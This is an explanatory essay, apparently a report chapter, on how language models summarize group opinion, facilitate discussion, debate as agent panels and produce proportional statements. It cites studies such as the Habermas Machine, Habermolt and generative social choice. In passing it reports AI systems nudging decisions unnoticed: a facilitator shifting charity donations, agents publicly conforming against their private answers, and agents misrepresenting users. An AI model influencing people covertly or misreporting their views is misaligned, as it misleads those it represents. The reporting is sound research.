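Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the minority's opinions influenced each statement. Software turned every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the researchers drew a line between a sentence that rejects the proposal and one that supports it, and found where each opinion and each group statement fell along that line. They could then estimate how much weight a statement gave to each side:

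> statement's position = (1 − *w*) × majority's average position + *w* × minority's average position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36.

Yet the majority side gained more supporters. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with some disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Average opinion also moved toward the majority's position. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this, because the larger side has more members who could switch sides by accident.

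These results are compatible because the weight describes a text and the other figures describe people. Suppose three supporters of a proposal are each at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two opponents are at 0.46 and 0.14. A proportional statement would be at 0.60. The group gets a statement at 0.58, which gives the two opponents a weight of 0.44, a little more than their share of 0.40. The table shows what happens if people move halfway toward the statement:

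| | Before | Everyone moves | Only the opponents move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supporter | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Milder opponent | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Stronger opponent | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Group average | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Either way, the milder opponent crosses the midpoint and the majority grows from three to four. The statement gives the minority slightly more weight than its numbers warrant, but it is still on the majority's side of the scale, so an opponent who moves toward it also moves toward the majority. If supporters don't move because they feel the statement already reflects their view, the average position also shifts toward the majority, as it did in the experiments.

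A minority could reasonably accept this outcome if its members changed their minds after reading good arguments. In the study, exposure to more statements on the majority's side did not predict how far a group moved toward the majority. This makes repetition alone a less likely cause of the movement, but it does not show that arguments caused it.

The weight is also an imperfect measure of fairness. A statement can fall between the two sides because it presents the minority's reasons or because it hardly takes a position, so a vague statement might seem to give the minority's views more weight than it does. The outside readers' ratings for informativeness suggest that vagueness is not the main explanation, but those readers judged statements written before any critiques.

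*habermas machine* describes one session from the study's supplementary materials, in which a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The chosen statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, an idea that no participant had suggested. The critiques led to only minor changes. Four of the five participants ended up opposing fines for non-voters, while one still disagreed. The dissenter, who had the strongest reason to object, dropped out before the end of the second round and so missed the final vote.

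### What the designers have not tested

In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues discuss several conditions, including larger scale, that a public consultation would face and the experiments did not. The experimental groups had at most five members, few enough for a human mediator to compete with the AI. With a thousand opinions, nobody could easily check whether the statement reflected them or included views no one had expressed.

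One proposal is to build a large agreement out of smaller ones. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. The system would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting groups. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage. But if one person at each table held the same view, every table might leave it out of its statement. The view would then not reach the later stages, even though 100 residents shared it.

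The predicted rankings may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Language models are worse at predicting the preferences of people who communicate in nonstandard English or in other languages, and they may also be worse at predicting those of participants who struggle to explain their views. The election would then favor articulate people even if it counted all the predicted votes equally. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. Nothing in the system ensures that the drafts cover a wide range of views, so even if the predictions are accurate, some participants might not like any of the drafts.

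Finally, the experiments relied on participants being sincere, and nobody knows how participants would behave if the result affected a real policy. Someone could exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement in their direction, and people who used the system repeatedly might learn to manipulate it.

### A thousand opinions in one summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested much larger groups than the Habermas Machine's. Researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinions on each of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs, tipping and online identity. Five language models then summarized sets of these 3,000 opinions, which the researchers call DeliberationBank. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated how well one of the summaries represented it and how informative, neutral and useful for policy the summary was.

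The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to judge summaries, then used it to score 18 language models. The best models scored about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst scored 0.55. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways. Some participants said that their opinion differed from most Americans'. Software also picked out opinions with unusual content, such as one that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The two methods mostly selected different people, but both kinds of minority opinion scored lower for how well the summaries represented them:

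| | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for people who said they were in a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Gap for opinions that software found unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers compared randomly chosen opinions with the rest, the scores differed by no more than 0.002, so minorities' lower scores are not just a result of their being small groups. But the scores come from the trained judge, not directly from people. The judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, and it may be worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary.

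This result looks less favorable to minorities than the Habermas Machine's, possibly because the procedures differ. Each DeliberationBank summary came from a single request to a model, with no election among drafts and no chance for anyone to criticize the result. But the missing critiques cannot be the whole explanation, because the Habermas Machine's statements gave minorities proportional weight even before anyone criticized them.

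Group size probably matters as well, because each person writes about a fifth of what the model reads in a group of five but only about a thousandth in a group of a thousand. The studies also define minorities differently. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a minority was the smaller side on a yes-or-no question, which is much easier for a model to recognize than an unusual reason for supporting tariffs.

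The measures could even disagree about the same text. If 10% of participants hold a view, a 300-word summary that gives it 30 words is proportional, but the majority will find their opinion in nine-tenths of the text and the minority in only one-tenth. If both groups rate how well the summary represents them, the minority will probably give it a lower score. It would then meet the proportional standard described in the opening section but fail Stray's test of equal approval. The gaps in DeliberationBank therefore suggest that people with unusual views have more reason to feel unheard, but they don't prove that models gave minorities less than their proportional share.

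### Does approval favor vague statements?

The voting-age example shows why it might. Suppose the model adds draft D, "Young people should have more say in politics," and all five people rank it second. D now beats A by three votes to two, C by three to two and B by four to one. It wins without being anyone's first choice, and it does not settle what the voting age should be.

Researchers who build such systems recognize the problem. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that selecting statements by how much people agree with them may favor bland ones that are too abstract to build a peace agreement on. It calls for an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is. *Agora* (2026), a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its support. Its scoring guide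 gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may be popular but low in quality.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared the two qualities directly in *HABERMOLT*. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent writes an opinion for its user, may propose a joint statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method then picks the winner from these rankings. For ten deliberations, the researchers compared the winning statement with statements from nine other methods, including a summary that a model wrote in one step.

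A GPT model and a Claude model judged the results. To measure how representative a statement was, they decided for each agent whether the statement or the plain summary better reflected that agent's opinion. They also rated how easily a policymaker could act on the statement, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

| Method | Better reflected the agent than the plain summary (GPT / Claude) | Ease of acting on it (GPT / Claude) |
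|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | – | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Summary with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's election | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both as representative and as practical as possible. The GPT judge's ratings clearly show this trade-off, but the Claude judge rated the specific summary nearly as representative as the election's winner. The size of the trade-off therefore depends heavily on which model is judging.

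The election's winners were vague. They scored around 2, meaning they gave a general direction without details. The plain summaries were no more specific, even though nobody had voted on them. In this test, the instructions to the writer affected vagueness much more than the election did. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winner to make it more specific. The participants would then need to vote again, since they might not support the added details.

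These results cover only ten deliberations, and AI judges assessed how well the statements matched opinions that agents had written. The results do not show whether the human users would have found the statements representative.

### Representatives that act while their users are away

The Habermas Machine requires people to write, rank and criticize, which limits how many questions they can consider. Habermolt removes most of that work by giving each user an agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions without asking them again. By the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

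The agents' opinions were often alike. Software rated the similarity of opinions within a deliberation at 0.745 on average when agents relied only on their notes, and at 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive, and opinions were just as similar when users ran the agents on their own systems as when the site hosted them.

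This fits the way simulated publics drift toward a model's default opinions, although only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and the users interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. It also means that a minority view can disappear before the election begins because the agent never submits it, and even a perfectly fair voting rule cannot restore it.

Users can correct their agents at any time, and the site emails them each week about an action that may have misrepresented them. But of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. A correction also changes only what the agent writes in future, so users have to find and fix any similar mistakes in earlier deliberations themselves.

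### An AI facilitator in a live discussion

An AI can also join a conversation among people without writing a statement for them. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 879 people, who helped decide how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three considered three charities at a time. Each person proposed a division of the money, chatted with the group by text for five minutes, and then proposed a division again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations.

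In the larger of two experiments, 225 groups each tried three arrangements in random order: no facilitator, an AI that summarized the discussion, and an AI that tried to correct problems such as premature agreement or missing reasons, often by asking questions.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but groups already agreed closely without help, so there was little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts did not support this impression. Messages were split about as unequally among group members as before, and people sent slightly fewer in total (14 per discussion instead of 15).

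The facilitators also affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Parisi and colleagues think this happened partly because the facilitators repeated participants' suggestions for dividing the money, which made unusual proposals more prominent. A facilitator can therefore influence a decision without favoring any charity.

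The researchers had not designed the experiment to detect such shifts, so other studies need to confirm them. If the shifts are real, participants would find them hard to notice, because each group sees only its own discussion and the bias shows only in a comparison of many groups with and without a facilitator. Measures of agreement and satisfaction would not reveal it either.

### Is looking for agreement deliberation?

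The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra thinks the Habermas Machine's designers have misunderstood what deliberation is for. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he objects that participants sit alone and exchange text with a machine, which finds wording they can all accept. They never have to face someone who disagrees, respond to that person's emotions or earn their trust. Sætra considers this friction essential because it helps people understand the values behind a disagreement. He suspects that the machine may find a compromise in wording without addressing the underlying conflict.

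Sætra also worries that people will examine an AI's statement less critically because they believe it is neutral. Parisi and colleagues' results give this concern some support, since participants reported more trust in the process when they had the same facilitators that shifted the donations.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes related criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organized around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of training data, voting rule and target each build in an idea of what deliberation should achieve. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. These objections extend the older dispute over whether groups should aim for consensus.

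The designers reply that people can find common ground without agreeing on the answer. They can accept claims for the sake of discussion without firmly believing them, or agree on a description of where they disagree. People may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they would have preferred another outcome. Tessler and colleagues add that the statements are proposals for people to revise or reject, and should be only part of a larger process with a balanced group of participants and expert evidence.

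They also see advantages in keeping participants apart. People who write privately don't have to worry about what the others will think of them. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they often said they had learned about other viewpoints. This answers part of Sætra's objection, but learning what opponents think is different from coming to respect them. America in One Room measured feelings toward the other party and found a clear improvement after a weekend of meeting in person. The Habermas Machine experiments offer no comparable evidence.

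The reply that a mediator could describe disagreement is convincing. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that designers could prompt the Habermas Machine to point out where a group disagrees. But the current system chooses the drafts it expects participants to rank highest, so a statement that records a sharp disagreement will win only if participants prefer it to one that smooths the disagreement over.

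## Which designs keep disagreement visible and still give an answer?

Deliberative polls protect disagreement with rules about who meets, what they read and what they have to declare. Similar rules have worked less well on AI agents than they seem to work on people.

| Feature of deliberative polls | Counterpart for agents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Private final judgments | Ask each agent for an answer that no other agent reads | In Keshmirian and colleagues' dilemmas, private ratings still shifted toward accepting harm |
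| No interim votes or declared positions | Show agents one another's reasons without the answers | Batra and colleagues tried this with one model, but the reasons usually gave the answer away |
| Balanced information | Give every agent the case for each side | In Jang and colleagues' simulated poll, this turned five of six models against the reactors, while the human panel barely changed |
| Mixed groups | Start with equal numbers on each side | About half of Fadel and colleagues' evenly split groups ended with only one side |
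| No duty to agree | Leave agreement out of the instructions | Nobody asked those groups to agree, and they still lost most of their variety |

These experiments used different tasks and models, so they do not show that such rules are useless for agents. But rules for human groups mostly guard against the wish for approval and the pressure to follow a visible majority. They cannot stop agents from drifting toward a model's default, which also happens when agents work alone. Fadel and colleagues' remedies mostly delayed the loss of variety. Other researchers have tried to fix particular weaknesses of debating agents.

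### Hiding who wrote which answer

In a standard debate, the program tells each agent which answer is its own and which came from others. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed those labels. Their program shows an agent its own last answer and another agent's as two numbered opinions in random order, so the agent has to compare them without knowing whose they are.

Labels can change how much each answer counts, even when the arguments stay the same. In the tally model from the same researchers' work on debate and voting, suppose an agent's tallies are 6 for its own answer and 4 for the other agent's. If it reads both answers and adds 3 for each, the tallies become 9 and 7, and it is more likely to keep its answer. If it adds 1 for its own and 5 for the other agent's, they become 7 and 9, and it is more likely to switch.

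To measure this, Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a model, with each copy reading one other, and looked at cases where the two disagreed. Neither copy is more likely to have the better answer, so unbiased agents should, on average, keep their own answer about as often as they adopt the other one. These are the results on medical exam questions:

| | Labels shown: adopted other / kept own | Labels hidden: adopted other / kept own |
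|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% / 27% | 50% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% |

Across five models and four sets of questions, labels showing who wrote each text made agents defer more to others in 18 of 20 combinations, and the effect grew in the second round. Batra and colleagues found the opposite bias, in which agents gave more weight to text labeled as their own. Removing the labels should weaken either bias.

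With Qwen2.5-32B, hiding the labels made agents with the right answer switch to a wrong agent's answer 64% less often, while agents with a wrong answer adopted a right one only 15% less often. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the three models the researchers checked. They explain that hiding the labels gives agents no new evidence about which answer is right, so there is no reason to expect the average agent to improve. Copies of one model may also agree on many questions from the start, leaving few cases where hiding the labels could make a difference.

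Anonymity could be a drawback if one agent knew more than the others, because the others couldn't tell when to defer to it. In a test with visible role labels, though, agents did not defer to expertise. They adopted a general assistant's answer 64% of the time and a doctor's only 52% of the time. The two roles were about equally accurate on these questions. The program can still show the names to human readers.

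### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

Anonymity cannot supply an answer that no agent has produced. Starting a debate with the five most varied of ten answers, as Zhu and colleagues did, can help, but the average number of distinct answers among the five rose only from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama 3.1 8B. This method cannot add variety when a model gives the same answer all ten times.

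They also trained agents to state their confidence and to use one another's. Because this training rewards right answers as well, they compared it with training that rewarded right answers alone. The table shows the average difference from a plain vote over the eight scores they report:

| Added to the debate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Varied starts | +1.2 points | +0.9 points |
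| Varied starts and training to pick the right answer | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Varied starts and training to state and use confidence | +2.4 points | +2.5 points |

Confidence therefore adds about two points for Qwen and a little over one for Llama. Varied starts need twice as many first answers, and confidence also requires training on questions with known answers. That requirement is a serious limit for political questions, which have no answer key for training an agent to judge when its confidence is justified. An agent trained on exam questions might express high confidence about immigration without good reason, and the other agents would have been trained to follow it.

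Both methods also end in a vote, so the losing answers disappear from the result. The simplest way to keep them is to publish the agents' first answers next to the final one. In Shu's test on computer code, the first answers often included dissent from a wrong majority, but discussion removed that dissent.

### Letting agents voice dissent

Some disagreement disappears because agents never state it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, studied this with a hiring panel of five agents that resembles the three councillors choosing a library site. Everyone reads a briefing with three points in favor of the weaker candidate and one in favor of the stronger. Each agent also has private findings:

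| | Points for the weaker candidate | Points for the stronger candidate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 3 shared + 1 private | 1 shared + 2 private | Weaker |
| Well-informed agent | 3 shared + 1 private | 1 shared + 4 private | Stronger |

Between zero and three of the five agents are well informed. In each of three rounds, every agent publishes a recommendation and may reveal one private finding. The program also prompts each agent separately for a recommendation that nobody else will see.

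Mansuri and colleagues describe such a panel with three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent whose private answer opposed the majority publicly sides with the majority.
- *a* is how often an agent that gives way in public also does so in private.
- *g* is how much more often reconsidering turns a wrong answer into a right one than the reverse.

When only a few agents are right, their number is multiplied in each round by roughly

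> 1 − *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *g*

The correct minority grows if *c* is less than *g* ÷ (*g* + *a*). With *g* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 27% a round if agents side with the majority 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they do so 70% of the time. The formula assumes that each agent sees at least three others, so that a single correct answer cannot form a majority.

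The researchers tested nine models with different instructions. When the prompt asked for an honest answer even if everyone else disagreed, agents sided with the majority less often and panels gained more from discussion. Asking agents to value cohesion had the opposite effect on both measures. Gains also shrank as *c* rose above its limit on two of three outside benchmarks. The pattern was unclear on the third, where agents had to combine facts from several documents.

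For four of the models, they then controlled the agents' public statements directly. Replacing every statement with the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Replacing each statement with the agent's own private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private. This is another reason a secret ballot, which matters so much for people, may do little for agents.

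Models that reason step by step before answering sided with the majority less often than GPT-4o-mini, but when they did, their private answers were more likely to change too. They also mostly shared findings that supported their own choice. Panels gained more from discussion in the six models where the researchers turned this reasoning off or down.

The word "withholding" overstates what the researchers measured. They compared an agent's public statement with its private answer from the previous round, so an agent that changed its mind because of a new finding also counts as withholding. In the reasoning models, the revealed evidence and the agent's new private answer both favored the majority in most of the cases counted this way. Still, adding an instruction to speak up takes almost no effort. Agents following it voice only disagreement they already have, whereas a devil's advocate argues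 an assigned case.

### Why different models still make the same mistakes

Mixing models seems an obvious way to get real disagreement. How much it helps depends on whether the models fail on different questions. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong:

| How their mistakes overlap | Questions the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | about 10 |
| 12 shared by all three, the rest independent | about 14 |
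| All 20 shared | 20 |

A vote removes most mistakes that only one model makes, but none that all the models share. On those questions the models all agree, so the user has no warning.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, debated 4,158 ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. On 586 questions, all three ended on the same wrong answer. They had disagreed at first on 469 of these, and discussion led them to agree. On the other 117, they had agreed on the wrong answer before reading one another's responses.

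For comparison, if three models each missed a quarter of the questions independently, with their mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong options, they would all start on the same wrong answer less than once in 4,158 questions. Even if all the mistakes on each question fell on a single wrong option, this would happen only about 65 times. The models probably share mistakes because they learned from similar text and because some questions mislead nearly everyone.

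Mixing models from different companies is still worthwhile, although it does not guarantee independent opinions. In Okawa's experiments, mixing weakened one-sided agreement, and answers to open-ended requests vary more across different models than within one model.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Since unanimity can't be trusted, Wang and colleagues added a rule that decides whether the panel should answer at all. It uses a statistical method called conformal prediction:

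1. After a debate, each agent gives a probability for every option, and the program averages them.
2. The program does this for practice questions with known answers and records the average probability of each right answer.
3. It sets a cutoff that about 95% of those probabilities reach. With 100 practice questions, the cutoff is the fifth-lowest.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option at or above the cutoff. If one option remains, the system gives that answer. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

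On average, the right answer will be among the remaining options at least 95% of the time, provided the new questions resemble the practice ones.

In chemistry, the cutoff after the last round was only 1%. If the three agents' probabilities average 97% for option B and 2% for option D, D stays on the list and the question goes to a person, even if all three voted for B. The cutoff was this low because agents were sometimes almost certain of a wrong answer and gave the right one hardly any probability.

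This table shows how often the rule referred questions on which the agents were unanimous:

| | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous and right |
|---|---|---|
| All eight subjects | 82% | 32% |
| Chemistry | 83% | 19% |
| Math | 11% | 1% |
| Law | 98% | 96% |

Without the rule, 14.6% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4.3% of those that passed it. The rule also led to the referral of about 1,100 questions that the agents had answered correctly.

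Results differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In law, the rule hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones and referred nearly every question. In math, it missed almost nine in ten unanimous errors, although there were only 35 of them. The 95% guarantee can hold for a subject overall but fail for its hardest questions.

A simpler rule, which referred a question whenever the average probability of the top answer was below 95%, did almost as well. It caught 79% of the unanimous errors but also referred 27% of the correct answers. Unlike the simpler rule, the statistical rule offers a guarantee and gives the reviewer a short list. The guarantee applies only if the designers fix the number of rounds in advance, and not if the system answers as soon as one option is left. Under that faster procedure, the system answered about 6% of the law questions and left the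 rest to people.

A referral rule suits questions with a right answer that an expert can find. In a dispute about values, the program has no right answers to use in setting the cutoff for referral.

### Several statements with a guarantee

A system can keep disagreement visible by returning several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for making those statements represent people proportionally. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people, and any 20 who share a view are entitled to a statement that reflects it.

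Suppose 45 of 100 residents want many more car-free streets, 35 want them with exemptions and 20 want no change. A language model looks for a statement that some 20 residents would rate very highly. The program matches the 20 people who like it best to that statement, sets them aside and repeats the search with everyone else. The result might be:

| Round | Statement | Residents matched to it |
|---|---|---|
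| 1 | Close many more streets, because cars endanger children | 20 who want broad expansion |
| 2 | Close many more streets, because traffic pollutes the air | 20 more who want broad expansion |
| 3 | Close more streets, but exempt deliveries and disabled people | 20 who want exemptions |
| 4 | Keep current access | The 20 who want no change |
| 5 | Close some more streets, with a few exemptions | The remaining 5 and 15 from the two larger groups |

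The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. If the program had left out "Keep current access" and matched the 20 people who want no change to statements they like less, the set would have broken the guarantee, because all 20 would have rated the missing statement more highly.

The rule requires only that one of those 20 people have a statement they rate that highly, so the other 19 could still be badly served. It guarantees nothing to a group of 19. In a group of 40 who share a view, at most 19 can be left without such a statement.

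The method also avoids the vagueness that can result from seeking a single joint statement. Suppose all 100 residents would rate "Make the streets better for everyone" 4 out of 6, while 20 would rate "Keep current access" 6 and the rest would rate it 0. Choosing the statement with the highest minimum rating would select the vague one, whereas choosing the statement that best satisfies a group of 20 would select the specific one. Fish and colleagues also require each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because vague statements would return if people could combine several to represent their views.

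The researchers tried the method on abortion policy. One hundred US residents described their views, and the system produced five statements. They then matched another 100 residents to the statements, 20 to each. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels, and only one gave a rating below the midpoint. The ratings don't show whether people thought the whole set was fair.

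### When the model's predictions are wrong

The guarantee assumes that the language model can perfectly predict how any person would rate any statement, and can always find the best statement for a group. GPT-4o came fairly close on the first task. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, and it put two differing ratings in the right order 87% of the time. It was poor at working out which people could agree with one another, so the researchers used other software to group similar views before GPT-4o wrote a statement for them.

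Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, calculated how errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predictions can be off by one level, and the statements the model finds can be one level less satisfying than it was asked for. The guarantee then covers only complaints about a gap of more than

> 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 levels

Suppose also that the model finds statements with only 80% of the possible support and effectively searches only those up to 75% of the permitted length. A group then needs to be about 1.67 times as large to have a claim, since 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 1.67. In the streets example, it needs 34 people instead of 20. These are worst cases, and the results in the researchers' simulations were much better.

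The follow-up also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, such as 160 words. Each group's share of the words then depends on its size. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the larger group gets nine-tenths of the words, because equal space would mislead readers.

Boehmer and colleagues compared their system with a single prompt that gave GPT-4o everyone's comments and asked for a proportional set of opinions. A failure in this table is an alternative statement that a large enough group would have had a right to:

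| Whose views | Average rating, 1 to 6 (system / single prompt) | Failures among sampled alternatives (system / single prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 reviewers of a contraceptive, all ratings equally common | 3.4 / 2.8 | 19% / 65% |
| 80 reviewers of a contraceptive, only extreme and middle ratings | 3.9 / 3.1 | 14% / 36% |
| 80 reviewers of an obesity drug | 3.4 / 2.8 | 10% / 39% |
| 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, on improving the city | 3.5 / 3.1 | 5% / 13% |

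The system did better in every case, but it still broke the proportionality rule and received only moderate ratings. GPT-4o also supplied those ratings, using a different method from the one inside the system. Nobody asked the reviewers or residents whether they felt represented.

### Mapping opinion or choosing a panel

The Bowling Green comments came from Polis, an online system that governments in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere have used for national policymaking. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and Polis groups people who vote alike. Its report shows which statements have support in every group and which divide the groups.

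Grouping can reveal a division that a simple count hides. Suppose Polis finds a group of 60 people and a group of 40:

| Statement | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the main street on Sundays | 80% agree | 75% agree | 78% |
| Close the main street every day | 90% agree | 10% agree | 58% |

Both statements have majority support overall, but only closing on Sundays has majority support in both groups. People write and vote on the statements themselves, so Polis does not depend on a model's predictions of their views. But Polis can highlight only statements that someone submitted, while generative social choice can write a new one that people might prefer. Polis also leaves the decision to somebody else.

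Plurals, the software library by Ashkinaze and colleagues, lets the user decide which personas are on the panel, which agents read one another's messages and whether a moderator combines the results. A user who wants to preserve disagreement can ask each agent separately and read every answer. Other people can inspect these choices and object to them, which is harder when a single model balances the views internally.

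But nothing makes the panel representative of the public. A panel with one agent for each position on car-free streets is useful for finding arguments but misleading about how many residents hold each view. A user could also keep changing the panel until it supports the conclusion they wanted. Even a well-chosen panel may drift toward the model's default views, because the model is still playing every persona.

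### From several views to one decision

A city cannot both close a street and leave it open, so somebody still has to choose after reading five statements or a map of opinion. The city could put the main positions to a vote and publish the count. The voting rule then matters, as it did for the voting age. Broad expansion wins if everyone votes for a favorite, but exemptions win head-to-head votes if people at each end prefer them to the other end's position. The city gets a decision under either rule, and residents can see from the statements and votes who disagreed and what they wanted instead.
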